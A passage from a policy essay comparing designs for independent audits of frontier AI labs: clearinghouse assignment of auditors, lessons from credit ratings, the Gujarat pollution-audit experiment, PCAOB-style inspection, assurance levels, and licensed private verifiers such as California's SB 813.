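When a lab chooses its own auditor, the auditor does better by lying than by reporting honestly, even if the chance of exposure triples. When a clearinghouse assigns the auditor, honest reporting becomes the better option even if detection stays poor, because the auditor's next job no longer depends on pleasing the lab.

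Rechecks would still be worth having, because a lab that couldn't dismiss its auditor might offer him something else, such as a well-paid job. An offer worth $1 million would outweigh the $0.5 million risk under assignment alone, but not the $1.5 million risk with rechecks.

The formula also leaves out laziness. The clearinghouse could suspend a bad auditor, but it assigns work by lottery, so barely adequate auditors get as many assignments as excellent ones. That gives auditors little financial reason to do excellent work.

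### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating is the usual example of the danger in letting clients choose who evaluates them. A credit rating agency grades the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. Until about 1970, investors bought ratings by subscription. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, an arrangement known as the issuer-pays model. It caused few scandals for decades, partly because an agency rated thousands of companies and did not depend on any one of them.

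Mortgage securities made some clients much more valuable to the rating agencies, because a few investment banks bundled home loans into securities and brought the agencies one deal after another. A bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the one that promised the best rating. The bank needed the top grade, AAA, to sell to cautious investors such as pension funds. In the formula, both q and V were high.

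Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

Some of this was honest error, since the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies suggesting that the conflict of interest mattered too. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency that rated securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia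 compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The penalties were large, but they came roughly a decade after the ratings in question. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $864 million in 2017. An analyst deciding whether to approve a deal in 2006 had good reason to worry more about losing the bank's business than about a penalty.

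Reformers tried to change who chose the agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign the agency that would give each new structured security its first rating. Section 939F of the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, instead told the SEC to study the idea and adopt it unless it found something better. The SEC did the study but declined to create the board, as Garcia and Siegel Singh recount.

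Opponents argued that rating agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. Both objections apply to an AI clearinghouse, and the second may be more serious there, because the public understands even less about what a safety audit covers than investors did about what a rating covered.

### The experiment in Gujarat

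Researchers have tested assigning auditors in another industry. Gujarat, a state in western India, has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

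The rules already contained protections that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements they reported.

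Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 of these plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
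- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges could not audit the plants themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

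Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal standard. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the colleges' readings. The new rules raised the auditors' readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing 50% to 70% of the gap.

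Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, they found that it reported more truthfully under the new rules, when someone else chose and paid it. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants probably had the most to lose from an accurate report.

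### Which part worked, and would it work for AI?

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them together. Either the random assignment of auditors or the rechecks may account for most of the effect. The higher fee may have helped simply by paying for measurements that auditors used to skip. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, though not from a random comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

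They also think the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. With rechecks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because it would win them clients. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would have reason to invent results.

Like the Gujarat program, the AI clearinghouse would assign auditors and pay them centrally. Garcia and Siegel Singh also say it would audit the auditors' performance, but their plan neither sets a rate for surprise rechecks nor ties auditors' pay to accuracy. The Gujarat results therefore support a stricter version of the plan. Rechecking one audit in five would be expensive, but the clearinghouse could reduce the cost by repeating only a few critical tests from each of those audits.

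The results are an uncertain guide to AI for several reasons, the most important being that some AI tests are harder to replicate. Two competent people who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but two competent teams that try to break a model's safeguards may get different results because one thinks of an attack the other missed. If the clearinghouse fined auditors whenever a second team disagreed, it would punish them for bad luck, and they might protect themselves by sticking to routine tests. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigation.

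Labs could also manipulate auditors' access more easily than the plants in Gujarat could. The plants knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, but a lab could give the auditor a different version of its model. Assigning auditors and paying them centrally would not prevent this, so the clearinghouse would need the power to withhold the audit from a lab that wouldn't let the auditor confirm which version it had received.

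Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of plants, but AI has a handful of leading labs and not many more evaluators who can examine them. Those evaluators often have ties to the labs or to the same funders. After excluding everyone with a conflict of interest, the clearinghouse might have only one or two evaluators to draw from for a specialised audit.

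Finally, the regulator in Gujarat could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. Plants presumably reduced pollution because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. An AI clearinghouse might still get more truthful audits without a regulator able to penalize labs, but labs would have less reason to fix the problems auditors found.

### When a lab can leave

Audits in Gujarat were compulsory, although about three in ten plants did not submit one in a typical year of the experiment. Under the clearinghouse plan, a lab that disliked its last audit would not have to request another and could hire an auditor of its choice instead.

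This brings back part of the pressure that assignment removes. Suppose the auditor from the earlier example now expects $5 million in profit over five years from all his clearinghouse assignments, and one lab accounts for 30% of the clearinghouse's work. If that lab left, he would lose $1.5 million. If a harsh report had a 40% chance of driving it away, honesty would cost him $0.6 million on average, slightly more than the $0.5 million he risks by lying. With rechecks, lying would cost him $1.5 million, so honesty would again pay better.

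With these figures, assignment alone keeps the auditor honest only if the lab provides less than a quarter of the total work. In an industry of five equal labs, each would provide a fifth, which is just under that limit, but the real labs are not equal. The sliding fee scale would concentrate the clearinghouse's income even further, because the biggest labs would pay the most. The scale protects small developers from high charges, but the clearinghouse would lose more of its income if a large one left.

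The clearinghouse would bear all of that loss and each auditor only part of it, so the clearinghouse's managers might feel more pressure than the auditors do. Garcia and Siegel Singh want the fees and payments to encourage as many labs and auditors as possible to take part. That is a sensible aim for a new institution, but it also gives the clearinghouse a reason to keep audits comfortable for labs. They would start it with a $50 million federal advance, which it would repay from future fees. Because those fees would come only from voluntary customers, the clearinghouse would be poorly placed to offend the largest one.

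Congress could make the advance a grant. It could also promise to pay the clearinghouse's running costs for several years, regardless of how many labs joined. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect the clearinghouse to need public money until its fees cover its costs, so the promise would mostly mean settling the amount beforehand.

The proposal would also make leaving more expensive for labs that want federal customers. The government would buy AI only from companies that obtained audits through the clearinghouse, and would apply the same condition to FedRAMP, its scheme for approving cloud services. But as described, the condition only requires an audit, so a lab with a terrible report could still qualify.

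Compulsory audits would address the problem more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit law, which MLex (2026) describes as the first of its kind in any state. Under that law, labs can't refuse an audit, but they still commission it themselves. Illinois could keep the requirement and let a clearinghouse choose the auditor, so that labs could neither leave the scheme nor shop around for an auditor.

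Making the payment compulsory may create a legal problem. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that the payment counts as a user fee and not a tax because labs choose to take part and get a service in return. A compulsory charge would need a different justification, which Congress could provide through its power to tax.

### Who would watch the clearinghouse?

Garcia and Siegel Singh favor a private clearinghouse partly because they think Supreme Court decisions have eroded federal agencies' independence and expertise. Besides *Slaughter*, they cite *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Yet they would have CAISI approve the clearinghouse's standards and fees and review decisions to suspend auditors. In 2026, CAISI changed directors repeatedly and stopped publishing its reviews, which makes it a weak guarantor of the clearinghouse's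 or the auditors' independence.

They concede that CAISI lacks the SEC's culture of oversight and think an independent digital regulator should eventually take over the job. They chose CAISI because it already knows how to test models and because Congress could act without first creating a new agency. The timing argument is reasonable, but a new regulator would be subject to the same Supreme Court decisions, so moving the job there wouldn't necessarily make it independent of the White House.

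The lottery would limit the damage, because an official who wanted to help a favoured company could not pick a friendly auditor for it. He would have to change the standards for every lab at once, for example by dropping a category of risk. The clearinghouse would publish its standards, so outsiders could see the change. CAISI's own tests are less protected now, because officials can suppress a single report without the public knowing it exists.

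Using many auditors would also reduce the risk that one team's mistake spreads to every lab, but the fund and the assignment system would remain single points of failure. If a lawsuit or a budget fight stopped either one, accredited auditors could be available to work but have no way to receive an assignment or payment. A law could let the existing rota continue automatically if this happened, with the money held in trust.

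The scheme would cost the government about $180 million over three years, including $100 million in the first. About $40 million of the first year's money would run the clearinghouse, roughly half of what the board that oversees American company auditors spent in its first year. Another $12 million would pay for CAISI's new standards and supervision. Separately, CAISI would need a regular budget of about $85 million a year, up from $10 million now. CAISI's budget may be harder to secure than the clearinghouse's, because lab fees would never replace it.

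### Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund

In a July 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a simpler way to separate labs from their assessors. They took their model from Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed a person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a type of inspection body that now tests products from cars to medical devices. The owners didn't wait for a law, and Koivula and Tlaie hope AI companies will also act without one, before a disaster happens.

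Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund would collect money from the leading companies, then select and pay the assessors. They mention the European Union's code of practice as one source of demand for assessments, but the fund would serve the whole industry, not just Europe. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, this comes to about $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

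The clearinghouse's fee for each audit lets a lab save money by requesting fewer audits or less thorough ones. A charge on AI spending avoids this problem because the lab pays the same however many assessments it receives, and its contribution grows as it builds more. Companies would still have to report their AI spending honestly, and many of them use the same data centres for other products.

The fund's managers would choose the assessors, whereas the clearinghouse would draw them by lot. Choosing would let the managers match a difficult model with the best team available, which could matter a good deal in such a small field, but it would also let them reward assessors who never cause trouble. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, but Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation achieves little if assessors still need someone's favour to get their next job.

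The labs would have more influence over this fund from the start. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the labs' own Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. But the plan has no government supervisor, so it is unclear who could sanction a company that stopped contributing.

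Koivula and Tlaie see insurance as a longer-term incentive for labs to stay in the fund, because insurers could charge less to companies with credible assessments. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* goes further and would require labs to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer that approved a dangerous lab would have to pay for the damage from its own capital. That is a stronger penalty than losing accreditation. However, the insurer would still want the lab's premiums, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the insurer's capital. The insurer would not pay for losses beyond that amount, so it would have little financial reason to look for the worst risks.

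## Separate standard-setters, auditors and inspectors, as in accounting

The clearinghouse would choose the auditors, pay them and judge their work. American accounting spreads these responsibilities more widely. Suppose a retailer wants to record a sale before the customer has paid. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rule on when the retailer may do so. A private audit firm checks whether the retailer followed it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit overseen by the SEC, then inspects a sample of the firm's audits to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions.

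The retailer still chooses and pays its auditor, so this arrangement keeps the conflict of interest that a clearinghouse would remove. It relies on inspections to deter auditors from being lenient. The roles also aren't fully separate, because the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, also writes the rules on how they must work. But the arrangement makes clear who checks the evaluators, and several writers want to copy it for AI.

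### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for applying this model to AI. It calls for private auditors to check a lab's safety and security as a whole. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft and sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Governments would supervise the auditors but leave most of the auditing to them, partly because governments struggle to hire enough specialists.

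The paper mainly warns about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about what he examined. A lab may have a riskier model that the auditor never saw, or may loosen a filter soon after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in small steps when working as an agent. A lab may also protect its public product well but store the model itself carelessly, so that a thief could run it without the safeguards.

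A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would set standards for AI auditors' work, accredit the auditors, inspect their audits, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. It could, for example, inspect an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access. A government would give final approval to the standards. To prevent any single government from capturing the body, Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would also have significant representation.

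Rules on auditors' independence are harder to copy from accounting. Barring lead auditors from owning shares in the lab they audit is simple enough. But accountants also worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier labs would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and there are hardly that many such labs. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with other business. It also calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that make auditors less dependent on labs, such as having a clearinghouse assign auditors neutrally.

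### Four levels of assurance

The same paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion:

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Versions of one system through an API, and a few internal documents | No glaring problems found, but the auditor relies heavily on the lab's word |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, with logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Direct evidence for the areas sampled, assuming that the lab is not deceiving the auditor |
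| 3, high | Several years | All models, detailed records of computing use, and authority to examine anything | Conclusions very likely true, unless the deception is extremely sophisticated |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Conclusions hold even if the lab is actively trying to cheat |

A hypothetical lab sells a chatbot with little knowledge of biology. The lab has also trained a larger model that only its own researchers use. That model exceeds the lab's danger threshold for helping to make pathogens, but the lab has not added the safeguards it promised for models above that threshold.

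An auditor at level 1 who spends three weeks testing the chatbot could truthfully write, "We found no evidence that this chatbot can help a novice make a pathogen." But he doesn't know that the larger model exists, so he can't vouch for the safety of the lab's models as a whole or say that the lab keeps its promises.

An auditor at level 4 would also account for the lab's chips. A lab with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days of computing in a 90-day period. If its declared projects used 6 million, the auditor has to find out where the other 3 million went, and she uses the hardware records to trace them to the larger model. She could then report that the lab had trained a model above its own threshold and let its staff use it without the promised safeguards. If she had found nothing, she could have reported that the lab carried out no undeclared training run above an agreed size, even allowing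 for attempts to hide one. She still could not rule out a wholly new method of evasion, or chips tampered with before delivery.

Both reports would be accurate, but a newspaper could easily report the first as "auditor clears lab". The levels also measure the depth of an audit, not the quality of the lab, so a level 4 audit could show with high confidence that a lab's safeguards are terrible. Customers may miss this if labs advertise only the number.

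Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 with enough investment. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic resembled level 2 in its length and access, though it examined only one question.

The paper roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The last figure looks low, because level 4 requires several independent teams and Thomas allows $1 million a year for a good AI engineer.

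### AVERI's work and donors

The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank cofounded by Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. AVERI tries to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. It researches standards, promotes policies that would increase demand for audits, and builds tools for auditors. One tool, BenchRisk, rates the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use it to vouch for a lab's private tests without revealing them.

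AVERI would do a little of all three jobs that the accounting model separates. Its staff helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. It plans pilot audits, though it does not intend to become a major auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says it also expects to press auditors to improve, as an inspector would but without legal powers. This overlap is understandable in a field with so few people, but somebody else should inspect AVERI's pilot audits.

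No donor provides a majority of its money. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, a charity that Gyges criticised for its links to Anthropic's investors, and current and former employees of frontier labs, but no executives. Five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered it free use of their models. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, works on insurance for AI risks, and two of its staff are among the paper's authors. The paper recommends that governments buy AI only from frontier companies with explicit insurance for AI risks, which could bring such insurers a lot of business. The first page lists the authors' affiliations, so readers can take this into account.

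### How accounting standards left the profession's control

Stavros Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, recounts the history of international accounting standards in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. In 1973 the accounting profession's organisations set up a committee in London to write the standards, which the profession ran as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. The threat was serious because the SEC decides which accounting standards foreign companies may use when they sell shares in the United States.

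In 2001 the international accounting standard-setter changed from a club into a board separate from the industry that paid for it. Its members left their accounting firms to work full-time, and a foundation paid them. Since 2009 a monitoring board of regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, has had to approve the foundation's trustees, who appoint the standard-setters. The regulators have no power over the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The United States uses those of FASB, which has a similar design.

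These reforms did more to limit the profession's control than to limit political pressure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments wanted to let banks avoid recording some losses at market prices. The European Union threatened to write its own exception, and the international board changed its rule within days, without its usual public consultation. FASB relaxed a similar rule in April 2009, three weeks after members of Congress threatened to legislate. In both cases, the banks got much of what they wanted by persuading politicians.

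### Gadinis's case for an AI standards board

Like Thomas, Gadinis thinks *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves any American AI agency under the president's control. To avoid that, he proposes a private board with independent members, modeled on the accounting boards. The board would write requirements for frontier labs, and a corps of auditors would verify that each lab had met them. California has begun to register AI verifiers, but Gadinis asks what standard they will inspect against.

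Gadinis believes the labs have already created much of the raw material. They publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities that would stop a release, and reports on each model's limits and failures. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and the company once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis argues that the European Union's AI Act largely copied such practices. Companies cannot, however, provide independent confirmation that they followed their own procedures.

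Starting from existing practice would make a standard quicker to write and easier for labs to accept. But the standard would then be based on the labs' own frameworks, which contain thresholds that the labs chose themselves. If a board adopted those thresholds as the industry standard, it could make a weak promise look like an independent judgment.

The history also suggests that someone would have to force the labs to give up control. Accountants reformed their rule-making body after the SEC refused to recognise its rules, and the full change took 28 years. An American agency could put similar pressure on AI labs, but Gadinis argues that the president controls those agencies. The European Commission, large customers and insurers might apply that pressure instead.

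*Beyond the Brussels Effect*, an article Gadinis co-wrote, offers some support for doing without a regulator. A newer board sets standards for companies' sustainability reports, and the article credits its success to its design and its roots in business practice. But that board belongs to the same foundation as the accounting board and benefited from its reputation, while an AI board would have to build a reputation of its own.

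### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Before 2002, large American audit firms reviewed one another. In January of that year, a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, by Deloitte. Congress created the PCAOB that summer in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers pays for most of the PCAOB's work, so an audit firm cannot cut its inspector's budget. The SEC appoints the board and approves that budget. Inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. They examine parts of selected audits, mostly ones that seem risky, and record a serious deficiency if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, points out that the PCAOB is the only American regulator of its kind that must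 publish a report on every inspection (*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

Selective inspection works only if the firms don't know which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2015, after doing badly in inspections, KPMG hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential plans with him. Over the next two years KPMG obtained more information about which audits the PCAOB would examine, some of it from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at the firm. KPMG staff rechecked the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it, and KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019.

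The leak let KPMG raise its score without improving its other audits, just as an AI model can score higher on a test when the questions are in its training data. An inspector of AI auditors would be at least as vulnerable to leaks, because few people have the necessary skills and the industry pays them very well. The inspector could reduce the risk by selecting audits at random just before each visit and by making departing staff wait before they join an audit firm.

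### Did inspection improve audits?

The best evidence that PCAOB inspections improved audits is a 2016 study by the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux. He compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that did not let the PCAOB inspect. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups of countries may have differed in other ways, but the comparison doesn't depend on the PCAOB's own grades.

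Those grades are less favorable. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency. The figures up to 2023 come from two Thomson Reuters reports, *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* and *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the later ones come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

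| Year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

After two decades of inspections, nearly half of the audits examined in 2023 lacked sufficient evidence. That share had risen since 2020 and has fallen since 2023. Either trend could reflect changes in the quality of audits, the strictness of inspectors, or the riskiness of the audits they chose.

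Audit firms add that the inspectors may be measuring the wrong thing. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* says that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025, apparently all by the six largest firms, led a company to correct its accounts. This shows that finding deficiencies rarely reveals false accounts, but not that the deficiencies are harmless, since an auditor who skips a necessary check has done a bad job even if the accounts turn out to be correct.

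Audits of brokerage firms remain particularly poor. PCAOB staff found fault with 66% of those they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The PCAOB has inspected these audits since 2011 under a temporary programme that publishes an annual summary instead of a report on each auditor. The auditors are often small, which may explain much of the problem, but without individual reports they also have less reason to fear public embarrassment.

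### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced four of the PCAOB's five board members and cut its budget, including board members' pay, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC could replace the members easily because in 2010 the Supreme Court had struck down their protection against dismissal.

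The PCAOB has become less demanding, though it still has a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In 2025, it completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before its chair left in July and five in the rest of the year (Cornerstone Research, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*). In June 2026, it proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Cohn (2026) also reported plans to close the office that represents investors (*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

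Kramer therefore doubts that the Big Four improved as much in 2025 as their results suggest. If the earlier trend had continued, their rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, and he calculates that a drop that large would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. Firms can ask the board in secret to change a draft report, and then ask the SEC, also in secret, to review the final one. The new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY. Kramer suspects interference but concedes that this is speculation.

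Some of the improvement is probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how much. The acting chair had already reported better preliminary results in 2025, before the new members arrived. Small American firms with little political influence also improved sharply. The rate at foreign firms in the large global networks rose from 24% to 26%, which would be odd if inspectors had become lenient everywhere.

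An AI inspector could avoid part of this uncertainty by publishing how many findings its board removed from draft reports, and why. It would also need the backing of more than one government. The SEC controls the PCAOB's board, budget and rules, so a policy change at that one agency was enough to change the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments make the appointments, which would make such a change harder, though the governments could also deadlock over a vacancy.

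### What would AI auditors audit against?

AI does not yet have an equivalent of accounting standards. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has written criteria for frontier AI audits that are both widely accepted and detailed enough. Existing laws mostly require labs to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard", governs how evaluators work more than what labs must achieve.

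Accounting rules usually change over years, and the definition of cash stays much the same from year to year, but an AI audit can go out of date within weeks if the lab changes a model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the goals of an audit fixed and let its methods change. Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse once those conditions no longer held.

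*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* proposes a permanent board that would keep updating the standards as AI changes. Frequent revision could favour the labs, though, because they can afford to send experts to every meeting. Europe already has a version of this problem. The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* argues that corporate representatives dominate many bodies of this kind. An AI board would need to pay independent members to work full-time, as the international accounting board has done since 2001.

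Auditors could start with questions of fact, such as whether a lab ran the tests it reported, released the version it tested, followed its own release rules and restricted access to its models. A second team could examine the same records and discover a careless audit. Whether a model is safe enough to release is a matter of judgment, so a second team's disagreement would not prove that the first had done bad work.

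## Competing verifiers licensed by the state

Most designs described so far give one body the job of writing standards, assigning auditors or inspecting them. The main alternative spreads the work among several private verifiers. A government decides what result it wants and licenses the verifiers, and each lab chooses and pays one of them. A flaw in one verifier's tests would then affect only its own clients, who could switch to another verifier.

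### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed such a market in 2019. Their fuller account, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), argues that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but voters never chose them to decide questions of value, such as how much discrimination to tolerate in hiring. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that governments set the outcomes and let private regulators choose the methods.

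They illustrate this with the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
2. The government sets the licensing criteria. At first these might be a general principle, for example that a company's tests must justify high confidence that known attacks can't make a model help terrorists produce certain toxins. A panel of experts judges what counts as "high confidence".
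3. Testing companies submit their methods, and the panel assesses them against the principle and licenses those that meet it.
4. Each lab picks a licensed company and pays it. The company tests the lab's models and sets requirements, and the government can authorise it to impose fines.
5. The panel keeps checking the companies' results, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

The private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because the licence fixes the level of safety they must achieve. One that finds a cheaper way to reach that level wins customers. Hadfield and Clark hope the profits will attract engineers and investors to build better testing tools. A private regulator could also work in several countries if each government trusted its methods enough to license it. A lab could then satisfy Canada and Japan, for example, through one contract, even if the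 two countries never agreed on a common standard.

All this assumes that a government can tell whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome. It can do so for self-driving cars by counting crashes, but catastrophes are too rare for counting to work. Suppose a lax regulator leaves each of its two client labs with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, while a strict one would reduce the chance to 0.1%. The government would wait 50 years on average for the first catastrophe under the lax regulator. In practice the panel would have to judge the quality of the tests, which takes the expertise that governments are said to lack. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need to hire technical experts.

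### California's SB 813

Fathom, a nonprofit, is the chief American promoter of this approach and calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its *Congressional Briefing* states that philanthropists fund the group and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. Fathom describes a voluntary version in which a government would set safety goals and companies could seek a "gold standard" seal from an IVO.

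A voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to join. SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that Fathom backed, originally offered legal protection. In the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would designate private certifiers, and developers would have civil immunity for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described the protection more narrowly, as an affirmative defence against certain claims, which a developer could defeat by proving that its model was certified. Each certifier's designation would last three years, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*.

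Strong protection of this kind would have made lenient certifiers more attractive. A lab that expected to lose $50 million in lawsuits would pay a few million extra to a certifier that was sure to pass it. The protection would also have weakened an outside check on certifiers, because lawsuits can uncover evidence that a certifier missed.

The bill stalled in 2025. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, said that the next version would change the type of legal protection, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. Legislators also considered creating a state AI commission to run the scheme, but dropped it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. It gives developers much less than the first draft did, and less than a bill in Ohio, HB 628, whose draft terms Citizen Portal summarises:

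| Proposal | What verification does for a developer facing a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 draft | Defeats the claims it covers |
| Ohio's HB 628 | Creates a presumption in the developer's favour, which the other side can rebut |
| SB 813 as enacted | Counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. The law sets no fixed term for a designation. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending one that take into account conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its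 funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any model.

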